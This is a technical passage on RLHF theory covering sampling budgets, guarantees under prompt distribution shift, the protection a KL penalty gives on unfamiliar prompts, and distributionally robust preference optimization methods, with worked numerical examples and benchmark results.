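Suppose a developer measures accuracy and c is 8. If the model solves half the prompts 90% of the time and the rest 10% of the time, the formula gives a K of about 2. If the success rates are 60% and 40%, it gives about 14, because most of the variation is then between responses to the same prompt.

Measuring the regularized objective near the optimum is a special case. The closed form for π* implies that r(x,y) − ℓ/η equals log Z(x)/η for every response to a prompt. With the true reward and no clipping, one response from π* therefore gives the exact objective value for that prompt, so K = 1 is best regardless of the resources that sampling requires.

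#### Why training needs more responses per prompt

These rules are for measuring a policy, and training can require a very different split. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with three base models, using about 120,000 Nvidia H200 GPU-hours. They scored each run on held-out problems from the same distribution. The best number of responses per problem rose with the computing budget and then levelled off. With 32 problems per batch, they tried up to 2,048 responses per problem but found no benefit beyond 512.

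This is because training has to find correct responses as well as measure how often they occur. At a success rate of 3%, sampling 128 responses instead of eight raises the chance of finding a correct one from 22% to 98%. Cheng and colleagues found that larger groups helped the model discover rare solutions to hard problems, and mainly made it more reliable on easy problems, which it could already solve.

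When hardware limited the total number of responses per batch, short runs did better with more problems per batch, and long runs did better with more responses per problem. Cheng and colleagues argue that the benefit of extra responses has to level off when the base model and the set of training problems are fixed. They compare this to supervised learning, where a larger model eventually stops improving on new examples unless it also gets more training data.

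## What do the guarantees say when prompts come from a different distribution?

Users may send a released model a different mix of prompts from the one in training. The theorems do not directly bound performance on the new mix, because they define suboptimality as an average over the training distribution μ. Even sharp recent results, such as those of Ji and colleagues, assume a single fixed prompt distribution.

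The guarantees extend to a new prompt distribution μ' if no prompt is more than M times as likely under μ' as under μ. A policy's regularized suboptimality under μ' is then at most M times its regularized suboptimality under μ. This holds because π* is optimal on each prompt separately, so a policy cannot make up for a loss on one prompt by beating π* on another.

### Prompts that become more common

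Suppose medical questions make up 0.1% of training prompts but 20% of later ones, so M is 200. A policy might have a regularized suboptimality of 0.17 on every medical question and be optimal on all other prompts. Its average suboptimality is then 0.00017 under the training distribution and 0.034 under the new one. To guarantee 0.01 under the new distribution, a developer would have to reach 0.00005 under the training distribution. That takes 200 times as many labels as reaching 0.01 under the training distribution if the sample complexity grows as 1/ε, and 40,000 times as many if it grows as 1/ε².

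The same ratio limits how much errors in a learned reward can grow. If e(x,y) is the squared error and the policy π makes no response more than C times as likely as π_ref does, then

E_{x∼μ', y∼π}[ e(x,y) ] ≤ M·C·E_{x∼μ, y∼π_ref}[ e(x,y) ].

For the optimal policy in the mathematics example at η = 5, C* is about 60, so the product is 12,000. A reward model with an average squared error of 10^-6 on reference data could therefore have a root-mean-square error of 0.11 on the optimal policy's responses to the new prompts.

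This is a worst case, in which all the error falls on prompts that have become more common and, within those prompts, on responses that have become much more common. Tang and colleagues prove a tighter bound that uses average ratios instead of the largest ones. Their prompt factor is the average of μ'(x)/μ(x) over the new prompts, which is about 41 here. Their response factor is the average of π/π_ref over responses drawn from π on the worst prompt, which is about 36. The average absolute error is then at most √(41 × 36 × 10^-6), or about 0.04.

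*Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) makes a similar assumption for contextual bandits whose context distribution changes over time. In every round, each context's probability must be between 1/A and A times its probability under a common distribution. A context's probability can therefore change by a factor of at most A² between rounds, so a 200-fold change requires A to be at least 14. No finite A is large enough if a type of prompt can appear in some rounds but not in others.

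Nobody can measure M prompt by prompt, because most long prompts occur only once. A developer can count prompts by type instead, but the figure of 200 holds only if the mix of questions within each type stays the same. If the medical questions in training are mostly about colds and the later ones are mostly about drug interactions, the true ratio could be far higher.

### Prompts that never appear in training

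The ratio is infinite for a prompt with zero probability under μ. Tang and colleagues exclude this case by assumption. A guarantee that covers such prompts needs some connection between the rewards for old and new prompts, such as shared features.

Suppose a reward is linear in two features, and 99% of prompt-response pairs in the reference data have features (1, 0) while 1% have features (0, 1). The matrix Σ from the definition of leverage is then diag(0.99, 0.01). A new pair with features (1, 0) has leverage 1/0.99, or about 1, and a new pair with features (0, 1) has leverage 1/0.01 = 100. With 10,000 ratings and a noise standard deviation of 1, the learner can estimate the first pair's reward to within about 0.01 and the second's to within about 0.1, whether or not either prompt appeared in training.

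Under a new distribution with matrix Σ', the average squared error grows by a factor of at most the largest value of vᵀΣ'v/vᵀΣv over all directions v. If the two kinds of pair become equally common, this factor is 0.5/0.01 = 50. If the new pairs have a third feature that was always zero in training, the bound is infinite, and more data from μ will not help.

The earlier theorem of Li and colleagues is stronger in this respect. Its guarantee doesn't depend on the new prompt distribution, as long as the training prompts determine every weight and the same linear reward applies.

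#### Why D² seems to promise more

Zhao, Ye and colleagues define D² as a maximum over every prompt and response in the model, not only those likely under μ. At any prompt, the squared reward error is therefore at most D² times its average on reference data. Combined with the quadratic lemma, this bounds regularized suboptimality by a term of order η·D²·log N_R/n under every prompt distribution, provided the learner can also compute the best policy for its estimated reward on the new prompts. In the two-feature example, D² is 100 even for shifts where M is infinite.

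However, assuming a finite D² rules out the hardest cases. If the rewards at different prompts are unrelated, D² at a prompt is proportional to 1/μ(x), so it is infinite for a prompt that never appears in training. A finite D² therefore requires any two candidate rewards that agree on the training distribution to agree on the new prompts too.

The bound also requires realizability on the new prompts, which training data cannot confirm. Suppose the only unknown in the reward class is how much a safety warning adds to an answer's score on any prompt. All training prompts ask about household chemicals, and an answer earns 1 with a warning and 0 without. The new prompts ask for poems, where the rewards are reversed. If the reference policy includes a warning in half its answers to both kinds of prompt, D² is only 2, so under the bound the squared error at most doubles. But a learner with unlimited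 data at η = 5 will add warnings to 99% of poems. Its regularized suboptimality on poems is 0.99, compared with 0.36 for the reference policy.

#### Pessimism on new prompts

The guarantee for KL-PCB, the pessimistic algorithm of Zhao, Ji and colleagues, can also be extended. Its proof bounds the loss on each prompt separately, so one can average the result over μ' instead of μ. The number of labels needed is then of order

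η·E_{x∼μ', y∼π*}[ D²(x,y) ]·log N_R/ε,

where D²(x,y) still refers to the original reference data. This requires good coverage only of the optimal responses to the new prompts, though it still relies on realizability there.

The version of KL-PCB for unrelated rewards gives every response to an unseen prompt the same estimated reward of −1, so the learned policy stays at the reference policy for that prompt.

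### What the KL penalty does on unfamiliar prompts

A KL penalty gives some protection even when the reward model is completely wrong about a new prompt. Suppose a developer clips the learned reward to between 0 and 1 and uses the exact optimal policy for it. No response then becomes more than e^η times as likely as under the reference policy, by the same argument that limits C*. At η = 5, this factor is about 148, so a response with probability 10^-6 under the reference policy stays below 1.5 × 10^-4. The same limit applies to the total probability of any category of responses, such as instructions for making a weapon.

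This limit holds on every prompt and requires no coverage, but it restricts only how much the policy changes. Suppose the reference policy answers an unfamiliar question correctly 99% of the time, and the reward model mistakenly gives the correct answer a reward of 0 and the wrong one a reward of 1. At η = 5, the wrong answer becomes 60 times as likely, which the limit allows, and the resulting policy is wrong 60% of the time. The limit also stops good responses from becoming common if they start out rare. It weakens quickly as η grows. Above η = 13.8, it allows a response with probability 10^-6 to become almost certain.

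A trained network may exceed the limit on new prompts, because the training objective includes the KL divergence only on training prompts. Suppose a linear softmax policy has one feature, which differs by 1 between the two possible responses to every training prompt. Training at η = 5 sets the feature's weight to 5, which multiplies the odds of the favored response by e^5. On a new prompt where the feature differs by 4, the same weight multiplies the odds by e^20, or about 485 million. A response with probability 10^-6 under the reference policy then becomes 99.8% likely. Clipping the reward doesn't prevent this, because the trained policy doesn't use the reward model when it responds.

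Developers can enforce the limit by rejection sampling from the reference policy with the clipped reward, which takes at most 148 draws per answer on average at η = 5. They can also add unlabelled prompts from the new distribution to the KL term, since measuring the divergence requires no labels. This controls the average divergence on those prompts but doesn't limit the probability of each response.

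### Training for the worst case

Several research groups have tried to prepare models for prompt shift with distributionally robust optimization, which minimizes the worst-case loss over a set of distributions around the training distribution.

If only the prompt distribution shifts and the reward class contains the true reward, the robust method has the same target as ordinary training. The true reward minimizes the expected loss at every prompt, so it also minimizes the worst-case loss. Any benefit from robust training must therefore come from how it uses limited data.

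When the reward class is wrong, ordinary least squares and a robust learner have different targets. In the previous section's example, the longer answer was better on 90% of prompts and worse on the rest. Ordinary least squares estimated the value of length at 0.8, and the resulting policy gave the longer answer 98% of the time. A robust learner that allows for the minority growing to 30% of prompts would estimate it at 0.4, and its policy would give the longer answer 88% of the time. This reduces the harm on the minority but makes the policy worse on the majority.

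#### Reweighting the training examples

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) apply this approach to reward models, PPO and DPO in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*. They consider distributions within total variation distance ρ of the training distribution, meaning that at most a share ρ of the probability has moved. The rise in medical questions from 0.1% to 20% is a shift of 0.199. In each batch, their algorithm moves a share ρ of the weight from the examples with the lowest loss to the one with the highest. With 100 comparisons in a batch and ρ = 0.2, the comparison with the highest loss gets 21% of the weight and the 20 with the lowest loss get none.

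For linear rewards, the robust loss provably comes within ε of its minimum after about 1/ε² training steps with about 1/ε² examples each, or about 1/ε⁴ examples in total. The same can be proved for DPO with linear softmax policies. The theorem for robust policy optimization assumes that every possible prompt has at least some minimum probability in training, so it does not cover prompts that have zero probability in training. The required batch size includes a factor of one over the square of that minimum. With a million possible prompts, this factor is at least 10^12.

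The reward models were trained from Gemma 2B on 400,000 comparisons and tested on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score.

| ρ | Average accuracy | Reasoning | Difficult chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.3% | 66.8% | 45.0% |
| 0.1 | 72.7% | 68.9% | 44.3% |
| 0.2 | 72.9% | 71.4% | 42.5% |
| 0.4 | 61.0% | 52.1% | 33.5% |
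| 1.0 | 46.4% | 44.7% | 32.3% |

The best average is 0.6 points above standard training, which is within the noise. Reasoning improves more, but difficult chat gets worse. At ρ = 1, the algorithm trains on little besides the hardest comparison in each batch, and some of these comparisons may have the wrong label. Average accuracy then falls below the 50% expected from guessing.

Robust DPO raised accuracy on MT-Bench from 61.1% to 64.4% at ρ = 0.4. It also raised accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution, from 60.9% to 62.2%, so the improvement was not specific to new prompts.

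#### Robustness still requires coverage

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, consider shifts in the distribution of whole comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and a label. They measure the shifts with either KL divergence or Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability moves and how far. A limit on KL divergence allows only reweighted versions of the training distribution, whereas a limit on Wasserstein distance can also allow new prompts that are close to old ones.

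Their theorems assume that the feature differences between compared responses span every direction under every distribution in the set, which is stricter than requiring this under the training distribution alone. Suppose the two responses differ only in the first feature in 99% of comparisons, and only in the second feature in the other 1%. A distribution that leaves out that 1% has a KL divergence of about 0.01 from the original, so the assumption fails for any set with a larger KL radius. The set would need a radius of about 0.88 to include the rise in medical questions.

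Xu and colleagues prove that the error in the policy's weights falls as n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.1 takes 10,000 comparisons instead of 100. Sahu and Wells (2025), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, find that this proof wrongly applies a bound for fixed weights to weights that depend on the data. They repair the proof and improve the rate to √(d/n), where d is the number of features.

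The theorems still assume coverage under every distribution in the set, now in every round of training. For Wasserstein sets, the bound on the squared error is proportional to d/(κ²n), where κ is the smallest variation in any direction. If features have length at most 1, κ cannot exceed 4/d, so the bound grows at least as fast as d³/n. The theorems also bound only the distance to the best robust policy, which may perform badly on new prompts.

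#### Changing the prompts themselves

*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) separately treats shifts in the proportions of groups, in the prompts within each group, and in the preferences. (The method is unrelated to transfer policy optimization, which has the same initials.) For prompt shift, it slightly changes each prompt's embedding, the vector that represents the prompt inside the model, in the direction that most increases the loss. It keeps the two responses and the preference between them the same.

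This applies beyond the training prompts, but it assumes that prompts with similar embeddings have the same preferred responses. Adding "not" to a question may reverse the correct answer but barely change the embedding. The guarantee again requires coverage, including on the altered prompts. The error in the weights falls as n^(−1/4), where n is now the number of comparisons in the smallest group, so halving the error takes 16 times as many comparisons in that group.

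Jian and Yang simulate prompt shift by replacing words with synonyms. The table shows how often each method, using Qwen2.5-0.5B, ranked the preferred response higher.

| Method | Average, original prompts | Average, synonyms | Worst group, original prompts | Worst group, synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.9% | 83.2% | 77.8% | 77.0% |
| Wasserstein DPO | 84.9% | 85.1% | 84.1% | 82.2% |
| Altered embeddings only | 85.9% | 84.7% | 83.8% | 81.1% |
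| All three components | 87.0% | 85.5% | 85.1% | 82.6% |

The full method lost 1.5 points of average accuracy under the shift, compared with 3.7 for DPO. In the worst group, however, its advantage over DPO was smaller on the altered prompts than on the original ones. Using synonyms is also a mild shift, since the task stays the same. With Llama 3.2 1B, even ordinary DPO lost less than one point.

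Results on unrelated tasks are harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B scored 24% on a leaderboard's mathematics test when trained with their KL method and 3% when trained with DPO. But the same model scored 19.5% on that test when Jian and Yang trained it with ordinary DPO on different data. Much of the reported gain may therefore come from an unusually weak baseline.

*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) reweights segments of each response instead of prompts. It reports more consistent results on mathematics problems under changes in wording and symbols, but it does not optimize for the worst case over prompt distributions.

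#### Should robustness target prompts at all?

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that robust methods should focus on noisy preferences rather than uncertainty about prompts, because developers control which prompts they collect and more data reduces that uncertainty, whereas human preferences remain noisy. Collecting more prompts from μ does reduce uncertainty about the training distribution, but it doesn't show what users will ask later.

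The argument is stronger when a developer can already collect some of the new prompts. A set of 10,000 prompts from the old mix contains about 10 medical questions, and robust training can only give those 10 more weight. A set of 10,000 from the new mix contains about 2,000 medical questions.
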